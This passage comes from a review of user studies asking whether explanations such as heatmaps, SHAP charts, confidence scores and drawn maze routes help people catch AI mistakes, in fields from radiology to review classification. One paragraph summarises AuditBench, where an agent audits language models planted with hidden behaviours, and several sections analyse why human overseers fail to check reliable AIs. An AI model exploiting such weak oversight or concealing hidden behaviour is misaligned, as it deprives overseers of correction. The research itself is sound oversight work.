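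Everyone in both studies had charts, so neither study can show that the charts made people worse at finding faults. Better evidence comes from the later experiment, in which 119 practitioners were less accurate with interpretability tools than without them.

### Faulty dog classifiers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with cruder planted faults. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company selling a program that identifies dog breeds. For each model, they saw photos of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps, which are feature charts that treat each pixel as a feature. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

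Besides a sound model, they saw four faulty set-ups:

- a model trained on random breed labels;
- a model whose final layer the researchers had reset to random weights;
- a sound model working on breeds that were not in its training data;
- a model trained on photos in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles.

Participants firmly rejected the first three, and mostly gave the wrong breed labels as their reason, which they could spot without a heatmap.

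The background model was a better test of the heatmaps because its test photos had the same matching backgrounds, so its labels were presumably mostly right. Most participants said the heatmaps did not highlight the part of the photo they had expected, but they didn't reject this model as firmly as the others, and some still recommended it.

The paper concludes that people failed to identify defective models from heatmaps. The average ratings are more mixed:

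| Type of heatmap | Sound model | Background model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how sensitive the output is to each pixel) | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies) | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients (a sum of gradients from a blank image to the photo) | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People told the two models apart fairly well with the first two types and not at all with the third. Nobody worked without heatmaps, so the successes may be partly due to the photos themselves, which showed the backgrounds clearly.

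No one could have found some faults from the heatmaps. In separate tests without participants, a training photo produced much the same heatmap whether its label was right or wrong. The heatmaps from some methods also barely changed when the researchers randomised a model's upper layers.

### Knowing what to look for

In a second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparison group. They studied "spurious signals", features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with the task. In one test, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children in one age group. To check whether a model relied on a signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched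 to the signal's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. Some saw only predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or concept scores. A concept score measures how strongly a prediction depends on something that the user has named and supplied examples of, such as stripes. The researchers warned half of the groups that there might be spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

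| What people saw | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people with both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model, so the paper concludes that the tools are ineffective when the signal is unknown. That is fair if the tester's job is to stop a bad model, but the tools were still of some use. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4, while people with heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty one a point lower. This suggests some sensitivity to the fault, though not enough for a firm rejection.

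The warning matters because a heatmap can reveal reliance on a hospital tag only if the tester picks an image with a tag in it, and a concept score covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test. One of the data scientists in the income study similarly complained that it was hard to evaluate the tool's output without a hypothesis. The red message about odd apartments presumably helped because it gave people something specific to check.

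Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. They often highlighted the planted signal even when the model did not rely on it, so a tester who rejected every such model would reject sound ones too. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still expose unknown signals, but its scores rate the explanation methods, not how well people use them.

### Practitioners in 2025 and 2026

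A more recent study gives little reason to think expertise solves the problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore data on the Titanic's passengers. On ten questions about the data and model, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. The gap is less than one question, and chance could easily explain it in groups this small. The experts were also young, as every participant was between 21 and 30.

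The interviews are more informative than the scores. Novices tended to treat SHAP's charts as the truth, while experts started from their own hypotheses and used the charts as a side check. When a chart looked odd because of the data or the model, several experts blamed SHAP and trusted it less, and only two recognised that the chart had exposed a problem. The experts who blamed SHAP missed the warning, as did people in the income study, who had explained odd charts away by deciding that the model was right.

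The best recent evidence on judging single outputs comes from Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, make 3,735 decisions about whether a case was risky. Participants always saw the model's score, sometimes with one of eight kinds of Shapley chart. None of the charts reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence, increasing the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly 50 to 60%. The professionals were not significantly more accurate than the other participants.

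Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the charts affected error detection, because it can hide a rise in missed errors. People did much worse when the model's score was far from the truth. They may have been following its errors, or the same cases may have been hard for both people and the model.

Few studies have directly tested fault-finding. In a survey for *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, 53.5% of respondents named debugging or improving a model as a goal of their explanations, but only 16.3% had run a user study. Some user studies measure people's opinions rather than the faults they find. The four practitioners who tried the error-finding tool in *HiBug2* (2025) all preferred it to an older one, and 37 practitioners rated highlights for code models in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025). *Understanding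 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, recommends a more useful test, in which people look for the cause of an error with and without an explanation.

Some tools may help. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) studied people using a model that detects fake reviews. Those who saw only the predictive words ignored them or invented reasons that had nothing to do with the model. Those given descriptions of the language patterns behind the words relied on the model more selectively. This is a qualitative finding about single reviews, but it suggests that a chart does less harm when readers don't have to come up with their own explanations for it.

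Software can check a whole model by searching through many explanations of its decisions to find patterns that nobody has thought to look for. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the sounds that drove a classifier's decisions, had AI models describe them and then looked for recurring themes. The method reliably uncovered shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. A person would still have to decide whether laughter is a legitimate clue.

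*AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI agent, rather than a person, a choice of tools for examining 56 language models with hidden behaviours. Tools that expose a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send the model varied prompts and examine its answers. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results, much as heatmaps that highlighted the scenery did not lead people to reject the dog classifier.

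## Medical images with heatmaps, certainty scores and stated accuracy

Unlike data scientists, many clinicians know little about machine learning, but they know which parts of an X-ray matter for a diagnosis. A doctor who sees from a heatmap that a program diagnosed pneumonia from the patient's bones has good reason to reject the diagnosis, since pneumonia is a disease of the lungs.

The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For this purpose, researchers have tested heatmaps, certainty scores for single diagnoses, and statements of a system's overall accuracy.

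### How a heatmap works

The simplest method is occlusion. A program covers one small patch of the image, runs the model again and records how much the output changes:

importance of patch i = f(x) − f(x with patch i covered)

Here f(x) is the model's estimate of the chance of cancer in image x. Suppose f(x) is 80%. If covering the middle of a lump lowers it to 50%, that patch scores 0.30 and gets a strong colour. If covering a corner of the image lowers it to 79%, the corner scores 0.01 and stays almost blank.

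In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of clinicians. The most common method was Grad-CAM, which uses the last layer of the network that still keeps track of position. This layer holds coarse maps, each marking where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if that pattern were stronger, adds up the maps and stretches the result over the image.

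Models for medical images sometimes rely on shortcuts, as *Mask of Truth* explains. A heatmap can expose this by highlighting the wrong part of the image. It is less useful when the model uses the right part but classifies it incorrectly. If a model classifies a harmless shadow in the lung as pneumonia, the heatmap will still highlight the lung, which is the correct region.

Radiologists faced a similar limit in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of software that judges how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and so find local errors, but it did not let them check the logic the software used to assign a stage from those lesions.

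### Biased models that looked at bones

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice when a model relied on the wrong part of an image. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states an online survey with nine cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting lung disease) were present.

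Clinicians judged the first two cases without AI, to measure their baseline accuracy. Six more cases came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Some of the models were sound, but the researchers had deliberately trained others to be biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted features that reveal age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

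Baseline accuracy was 73%. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, gives these changes from it:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points. The heatmaps recovered about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed more conditions that the patients did not have, and the heatmaps did little to prevent this.

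The heatmaps did not protect clinicians from a bad model, but unlike the visible weights for apartment prices, they did not make things worse. Clinicians were slightly more accurate with heatmaps for both kinds of model.

The failure is still striking because the researchers made the fault as obvious as they could. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models focused entirely on areas unrelated to the condition, and that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the models.

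To use such a heatmap, a clinician has to look at it, know that the bright areas drove the prediction, conclude that the prediction is worthless and return to her own reading of the case. She could fail at any of these steps. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked doctors' eye movements and, according to the review by Ud Din and colleagues, found that the doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. The review also describes a test in which 27 eye doctors often overestimated how well they understood a model's outputs.

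Heatmaps from sound models can also look odd. The radiologists in Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022), *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, found the heatmaps unintuitive at first. The colour mostly fell on the border between a tumour and the tissue around it, while the radiologists were studying the lesion itself. Someone who is used to strange heatmaps has less reason to be alarmed by another one.

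One remedy is to tell people what a bad heatmap looks like. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, a 2025 ultrasound study, advised radiologists to doubt a prediction when its heatmap focused beyond the tumour's edges or was mostly blue. The study compared radiologists with and without the whole system, so its results can't isolate the effect of this advice. Each model would also need its own rule, since colour around the edge of a tumour was normal in Jungmann's mammograms.

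### Adding the model's verdict and its certainty

Jungmann and colleagues tested heatmaps together with certainty scores. Four radiologists classified 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant from cropped mammograms, without any information about the patients. All the lesions had looked suspicious enough to biopsy, and the biopsy results, 99 malignant and 101 benign, served as the correct answers.

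The radiologists classified every image without help, and did so again six weeks later. In the second session, they then saw the model's occlusion heatmap, followed by its verdict and a certainty score from 0 to 100%. They could change their answer after each step.

Average accuracy was 75.0% without help, 75.3% with the heatmap (p = 0.839) and 77.8% with the heatmap, verdict and certainty (p = 0.045). When radiologists changed an answer because of the heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% for other changes. However, the published figures for the heatmap stage are slightly inconsistent. The sensitivity and specificity imply an accuracy of about 76.5% rather than 75.3%, and if most changes were wrong, accuracy should have fallen from its level just before that stage.

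The final gain of 2.8 points is about 22 readings out of 800. It came from a model that was right about 73% of the time, slightly less often than the radiologists. A less accurate model's advice can still help if it makes mistakes on different cases and its certainty scores give some idea of when to follow it. All four radiologists said the model's certainty affected how much they trusted its answer. They reported revising their own answers when the model was 70–80% certain and the heatmap looked plausible.

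The design makes it hard to say what produced the gain. The additions always came in the same order, so part of the improvement may come from looking at an image again. A second look could easily matter, because the radiologists often disagreed with their own earlier answers. Agreement between their two unaided readings ranged from 0.31 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The verdict and the certainty score also appeared together, so their effects can't be separated. Four radiologists from one institute are also too few to represent the profession.

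Jungmann and colleagues do not break the results down by whether the model was right, so the effect on error detection is unknown. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) report this breakdown for a similar sequence in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. In 2021, they asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, to look for injuries in images of arms and hands. Participants answered unaided, then with a heatmap, and then with the AI's verdict and its percentage confidence. The AI got only 12 of the 21 examinations right.

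| Accuracy | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

As in Jungmann's experiment, the heatmap alone made little difference overall, and the AI's verdict raised accuracy. But the whole gain came from cases where the AI was right, and accuracy fell by about five points where it was wrong, or nearly ten among students. If these averages held, the verdict would raise overall accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 26% of the time, which should include almost any system a hospital might buy.

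Rainey and colleagues found a significant change for the cases that the AI got right (p = 0.002) but not for those it got wrong, so the fall in the latter may be due to chance. For images that contained an injury, accuracy fell significantly after the heatmap (p = 0.015), but the verdict then raised it above its level before the heatmap.

The confidence scores gave participants little protection, since an inaccurate model can still report high confidence. In one of the examinations with an injury, the AI was wrong with 99.3% confidence. The testing conditions were far from clinical, as most participants used a phone or a home computer, only 3% used a diagnostic display, and each person saw just three examinations.

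### Stating how many cancers the aid finds

A certainty score concerns a single case, but designers can also tell an overseer how reliable the system is in general. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) call this general information "transparency" in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*. They recruited about 645 people online and trained them to spot a cancer in a mammogram. The participants then judged 200 mammograms, 12 (6%) of which contained a cancer.

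Six groups of about 100 people had a simulated detection aid that drew a red box around suspicious areas. The aid found 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and at each level only one of the two groups knew the figure. A seventh group of 44 people worked without an aid.

The aid also made false alarms, which were equally common in all six groups:

| Share of cancers found | Boxes around a cancer | Boxes in the wrong place on a scan with cancer | Boxes on healthy scans |
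|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4 | 4 | 47 |
| 67% | 8 | 2 | 47 |
| 83% | 10 | 1 | 47 |

The instructions for the best aid correctly said that the red box would highlight the cancer 83% of the time. A participant could easily have misread this as the chance that any given box contained a cancer. That chance was only 17% (10 of 58 boxes), because healthy scans were much more common.

Knowing the aid's accuracy had these effects across the three levels:

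| Measure | Effect of knowing the accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | No difference | 0.90 |
| False alarms | More | 0.002 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Lower | 0.02 |
| Response bias | Readier to report a cancer | 0.005 |

People who knew the model's accuracy called back more healthy women without finding more cancers. The effects were small, each accounting for less than 2% of the variation between participants. Kunar and colleagues did not preregister the study, but they report every measure they took.

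The increase in false alarms was about a third of a standard deviation for the 33% aid, just under half for the 67% aid, and almost zero for the 83% aid (p = 0.85). Kunar and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy made people trust the aid too much. If so, or if people had misread the percentage as the chance that a box was right, the effect should have been largest for the 83% aid.

The researchers' other suggestion, that people may have stopped using an aid once they learned it was poor, fits better. The comparison with the unaided group supports this. People who didn't know the accuracy of the 33% aid made significantly fewer false alarms than people without an aid, and those who didn't know the accuracy of the 67% aid showed a similar difference that fell just short of the study's strict threshold for significance. People who knew the accuracy of either of these aids did not differ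 significantly from the unaided group on any measure. People with the 83% aid had a higher d′ than people without an aid, whether or not they knew its accuracy.

Stating the accuracy thus mostly removed a benefit of the aid and did not leave people worse off than they would have been working alone. The benefit may have come from scans without a box. Three quarters of the healthy scans had none, and people who assumed the aid was good could take this as a sign that a scan was healthy. People who knew that the aid missed two cancers in three had less reason to feel reassured. Their caution was sensible, but it did not help them find the missed cancers, as it should have in some cases.

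It is hard to tell from these results how well people caught the aid's mistakes, because the analysis pools healthy scans with and without a false box, and cancers the aid marked with those it missed. The researchers also didn't ask participants what they thought of the aid. In real screening, radiologists have far more skill than these participants and see cancers much less often.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

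Clinicians, too, may read the absence of a prediction as an all-clear. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked whether hiding a model's wrong predictions was safer than showing them. In this preregistered online survey, 259 clinicians chose whether to give patients with respiratory failure antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

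Everyone began with three cases without AI. In the next six, one group saw a score from 0 to 100 for each condition. For the other group, the system replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message meant the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that they should judge for themselves.

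The results for the predictions that the system hid or would have hidden were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

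Seeing the mostly wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points (p < 0.001). Withholding them brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still left more conditions untreated than when they had no AI (p < 0.05). Jabbour and colleagues suggest clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent. Clinicians may also have paid more attention to the conditions whose scores they could see.

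Untreated conditions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more doctors and more older people. The researchers compared each AI group only with the cases without AI, so they did not test whether the improvement from 50% to 55% was significant. Their system also had access to the right answers, which a real one would not, so it could hide every wrong prediction.

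### Conflicting results from other clinicians

Many studies of explanations in medicine measure whether clinicians like them, and they usually do. Of the 33 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six of the review's 51 studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

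Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) provide the clearest evidence of harm in the review. They gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer diagnoses. The extra detail lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest version and made the system harder to understand, while trust did not change. Information overload would produce this pattern, but a poorly designed explanation could too.

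Larger experiments mostly found that heatmaps made no difference. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists and found that heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions, even with numerical details added. Jin and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

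Results from real clinics conflict. In Carlile and colleagues (2020), 45 doctors in an emergency department used an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps on chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic and did not change their diagnoses. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that an explainable system significantly improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. Both studies tested the AI and its explanations together, so it is hard to tell what effect the explanations had.

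The most favourable result for heatmaps appears in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026). Three radiologists went from 96.7% to 99.9% accuracy on 912 images when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, and read the scans about 25% faster. But they had always read the same scans without heatmaps first. The heatmaps also matched the tumours closely, so they were useful for locating tumours whether or not they explained the model's reasoning. The result therefore can't show how radiologists perform when a heatmap highlights the wrong area.

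A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), covered explanations of every kind. Of 13 studies that measured clinicians' performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse.

Some of this variation may depend on whether an explanation gives people a reason to disagree. Cabitza and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues report that this improved accuracy and matched the clinicians' trust more closely to the AI's reliability, though a sample of ten is too small to be conclusive.

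Written explanations that argue only for the AI's answer seem riskier. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large experiment with clinical experts, found that they led to severe over-reliance, although they could help when accompanied by a heatmap. Explanations were most useful when right advice came with a correct explanation and wrong advice with a visibly faulty one. A fluent, accurate-sounding argument for a wrong diagnosis gives the clinician no sign of the error.

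## Text questions and mazes with explanations of the answer

Explanations are easier to study with reviews, exam questions and puzzles than with medical diagnoses, because almost anyone can attempt these tasks and they have clear right answers. In text experiments, explanations tended to make people accept more of an AI's mistakes, but in large mazes, drawing the AI's route made people accept far fewer.

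### Reviews and law-school questions

Several early studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people were, so anything that made people follow its advice more often would have raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person working alone. They wanted to know whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does separately, which they call complementary performance.

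They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk for three tasks:

| Task | Questions | AI accuracy | Unaided accuracy in pilot | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 87% | Highlighted words |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 85% | Highlighted words |
| Law School Admission Test (LSAT) questions with four options | 20 | 65% | 67% | An argument of one or two sentences |

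Each group had about 100 people. For each task, one group worked alone and the others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some of these groups also saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer, its top two answers, or one or two answers depending on its confidence.

The highlights on the reviews came either from a program that estimates each word's influence on the model or from a researcher who picked out a convincing phrase. Researchers supplied all the arguments for the LSAT questions. They took those for right answers from a preparation book and made up those for wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length, so a wrong recommendation came with an argument as polished as a right one.

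People learned after each question whether they had answered correctly. On the reviews, they earned five cents per correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer (p = 0.24 for the last difference). The AI scored 84%, so people with its help did better than either alone. This was also true on the other two tasks, but no type of explanation significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence.

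On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the overall averages. A beer review has only two possible answers, so on the reviews people accepted more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews. People's overall accuracy fell by one point even though it rose on those 42, so if the rounded averages are exact, it fell by more than six points on the other eight. Bansal and colleagues give significance tests for the overall averages but not for this split.

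One of their examples suggests how a highlight can mislead. A review opens with praise and ends with complaints, and the AI highlights the opening and calls the review positive. A reader in a hurry can stop reading after the praise. In a pilot study, highlighting the words that supported each answer weakened this effect. Among people who saw explanations and described how they used the AI, 42% mentioned the explanations, but only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

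The confidence score was also hard to improve on. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes on the beer reviews were in the half where it was less confident. Someone who copied the AI's answers on the other half would get 24 of 25 right. If she judged the less confident half herself, with the 82% accuracy of people working alone, she would get about 20.5 of those 25 right. Her overall accuracy would be 89%, the same as that of people who had the confidence score.

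On book reviews, by contrast, explanations of the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust the AI on this task because most of its mistakes were on reviews that most people found easy. In a sample of written responses, 30% of people in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% in the beer task and 11% in the LSAT task.

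### Mazes with the AI's route drawn in

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some people also saw the AI's route as a line through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

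The researchers count any acceptance of a wrong suggestion as over-reliance, even in mazes the person would have got wrong anyway. Someone guessing at random would pick the AI's wrong exit 25% of the time.

Across five studies they recruited 731 people through Prolific, an online recruitment site, and reused some groups for later comparisons:

| Study | People | What varied | Acceptance of wrong suggestions |
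|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of maze; route drawn or not | Lower with the route in large mazes; no clear difference in small and medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half from Study 1 | Route drawn or written out | Lower with the drawn route in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286, including 31 new people | Five displays, all with large mazes | 0% when the line changed colour at the wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct maze; route drawn or not | Lower with the larger bonus and with the drawn route |
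| 5 | 76 | Pay that people would give up for an explanation | Not the outcome |

The size of the effect in Study 1 follows from a statistical model in an earlier paper on the same work, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*. The chance that a typical person accepts a wrong suggestion in a typical large maze is

1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is 0.69 without the route and 0.69 − 1.68 = −0.99 with it. That gives about 67% without the route and 27% with it. The route also raised overall accuracy in large mazes, according to an exploratory analysis. In small mazes people accepted almost no wrong suggestions, with or without the route.

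The written directions in Study 2 ("left, up, right" and so on) contained the same information as the line, but a person had to trace them through the maze. People who saw them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who saw no explanation.

Study 3 tested more obvious displays. For 16 people, the line stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, it turned blue after the wall, and none of these 15 accepted a wrong suggestion. The study was exploratory and had only a few dozen wrong suggestions, so the true rate of accepting them could well be several per cent.

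The blue line also depends on software that can detect where the route breaks the rules, and such software could reject the suggestion without a person. The display is in effect an error alarm, so its success is little evidence that it would help with mistakes no program can detect.

In Study 4, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about two and a half times as high when a correct answer earned one cent as when it earned 50 cents. In Study 5, people chose between 100 credits to solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion and fewer credits to solve it with an explanation too. The lower offer was adjusted according to their choices. In medium mazes, people would give up about 25 credits for the drawn route but about 7 for the written directions.

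### The costs and benefits of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. A person can accept the AI's answer, do the task herself, or check the answer, and she tends to choose whichever gives the best return for her effort.

Suppose a correct answer earns her 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and she always succeeds when she solves or checks a maze carefully. Her effort can also be priced in cents:

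1. Accepting costs no effort and earns 0.8 × 50 = 40 cents on average.
2. Solving a large maze takes 20 cents' worth of effort, so it leaves her with 50 − 20 = 30 cents.
3. Checking a drawn route takes 3 cents' worth of effort. One time in five the route is wrong and she has to solve the maze as well, which adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 cents on average. She keeps 50 − 3 − 4 = 43 cents.

With the drawn route, checking is her best option. Without it, she accepts. The same calculation for other cases gives:

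| Case | Accept | Solve | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, drawn route | 40 | 30 | **43** |
| Large maze, written directions (15 cents to check) | **40** | 30 | 31 |
| The same, with a reward of 150 cents | 120 | 130 | **131** |
| Small maze, drawn route (2 cents to solve, 1 to check) | 40 | 48 | **48.6** |

In the small maze, solving is nearly as good as checking, so she would catch the AI's mistakes without the route.

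More generally, let B be her reward, r the chance that the AI is right, s the effort of solving and c the effort of checking. Checking beats accepting when

c < (1 − r)(B − s).

In the large maze, checking is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 6 cents. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the limit would be 0.3 cents. As an AI becomes more reliable, a person has less reason to check it, even if its remaining mistakes are serious. B is the overseer's own reward, so she will check too little if a missed error mostly harms other people.

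Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to explain why Bansal's explanations did not reduce over-reliance. The reviews were easy enough to judge without help, and the LSAT arguments were complicated to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos adds that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to verify than doing the task by hand.

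But effort alone doesn't explain why explanations would make people accept more mistakes, only why they might fail to help. To make people accept more mistakes, an explanation must also raise the person's estimate of r. Suppose solving a question takes effort she values at 8 cents. At 80% reliability, solving it is worth 42 cents and accepting the answer is worth 40, so she solves it. If a fluent argument convinces her that the answer is 90% likely to be right, accepting it seems worth 45 cents, so she accepts it. The written directions in the mazes had no such effect, perhaps because a list of turns is less persuasive than an argument.

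The evidence for the account comes from a single kind of puzzle. The researchers had first preregistered two similar studies that used questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both early because the effects looked small, then changed the task and revised their hypotheses. They think even the long passages were too easy, since many participants said they had skimmed for keywords. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the account holds for text.

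### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people and AI perform better together only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. An explanation can do this without describing how the AI reached its answer. For example, a person can verify that Einstein was born in Ulm from a passage in a trusted source that states it. Highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to verify that the review is positive, because the rest may be critical.

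Mazes are an ideal case because finding a route can take a long search, while checking one only requires following it. If the question were which of three exits was closest, drawing one route would help less. Fok and Weld expect that people would then need to see the shortest route to each exit.

The LSAT questions resemble this harder maze. An argument for one option can sound good even when another option is better, so a reader still has to consider the alternatives. Arguments for the AI's top two answers did not significantly help either, but they covered only two of the four options.

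Fok and Weld also compare 29 results from earlier experiments, including those on apartment prices, reviews, LSAT questions and mazes. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five cases, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases, they did not. Two of the remaining three are from experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which confidence scores without explanations worked just as well.

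The pattern is very clean, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. A stronger test would have people rate how easily they can check an explanation, or time how long checking takes, before anyone knows whether the explanation helps.

The written maze directions let people verify the exit as surely as the drawn line did, but they did not reduce over-reliance, which shows why ease of verification matters. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree, which brings their thesis close to the cost-benefit account. The book review results fit their thesis less well, because highlights that people could not use to verify an answer still seemed to help them notice wrong ones.

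A legal route through a maze proves that the exit works, but a route through a wall does not prove that the exit is wrong, because another route might lead there. In the experiments, every route through a wall came with a wrong exit, so participants could safely reject those exits. Outside the experiments, an AI can give a bad reason for a right answer, so someone who rejects every badly explained answer will reject some right ones.

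Fok and Weld would not count every accepted mistake as a fault. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, they think the person should accept the AI's answer when she is unsure, even if it later turns out to be wrong. That is sensible if she wants the best answer on average, but an overseer who does this will catch almost none of the AI's mistakes unless she can easily verify its answers.

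### Written reasons and highlights for judging tutors

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared written reasons and highlights on the same task. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort rather than talent. Each person judged 20 responses with each of five displays. GPT-4 supplied the labels, reasons and highlights, and the researchers chose responses so that 16 of its 20 labels were right.

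These are averages over both groups, calculated from the published figures:

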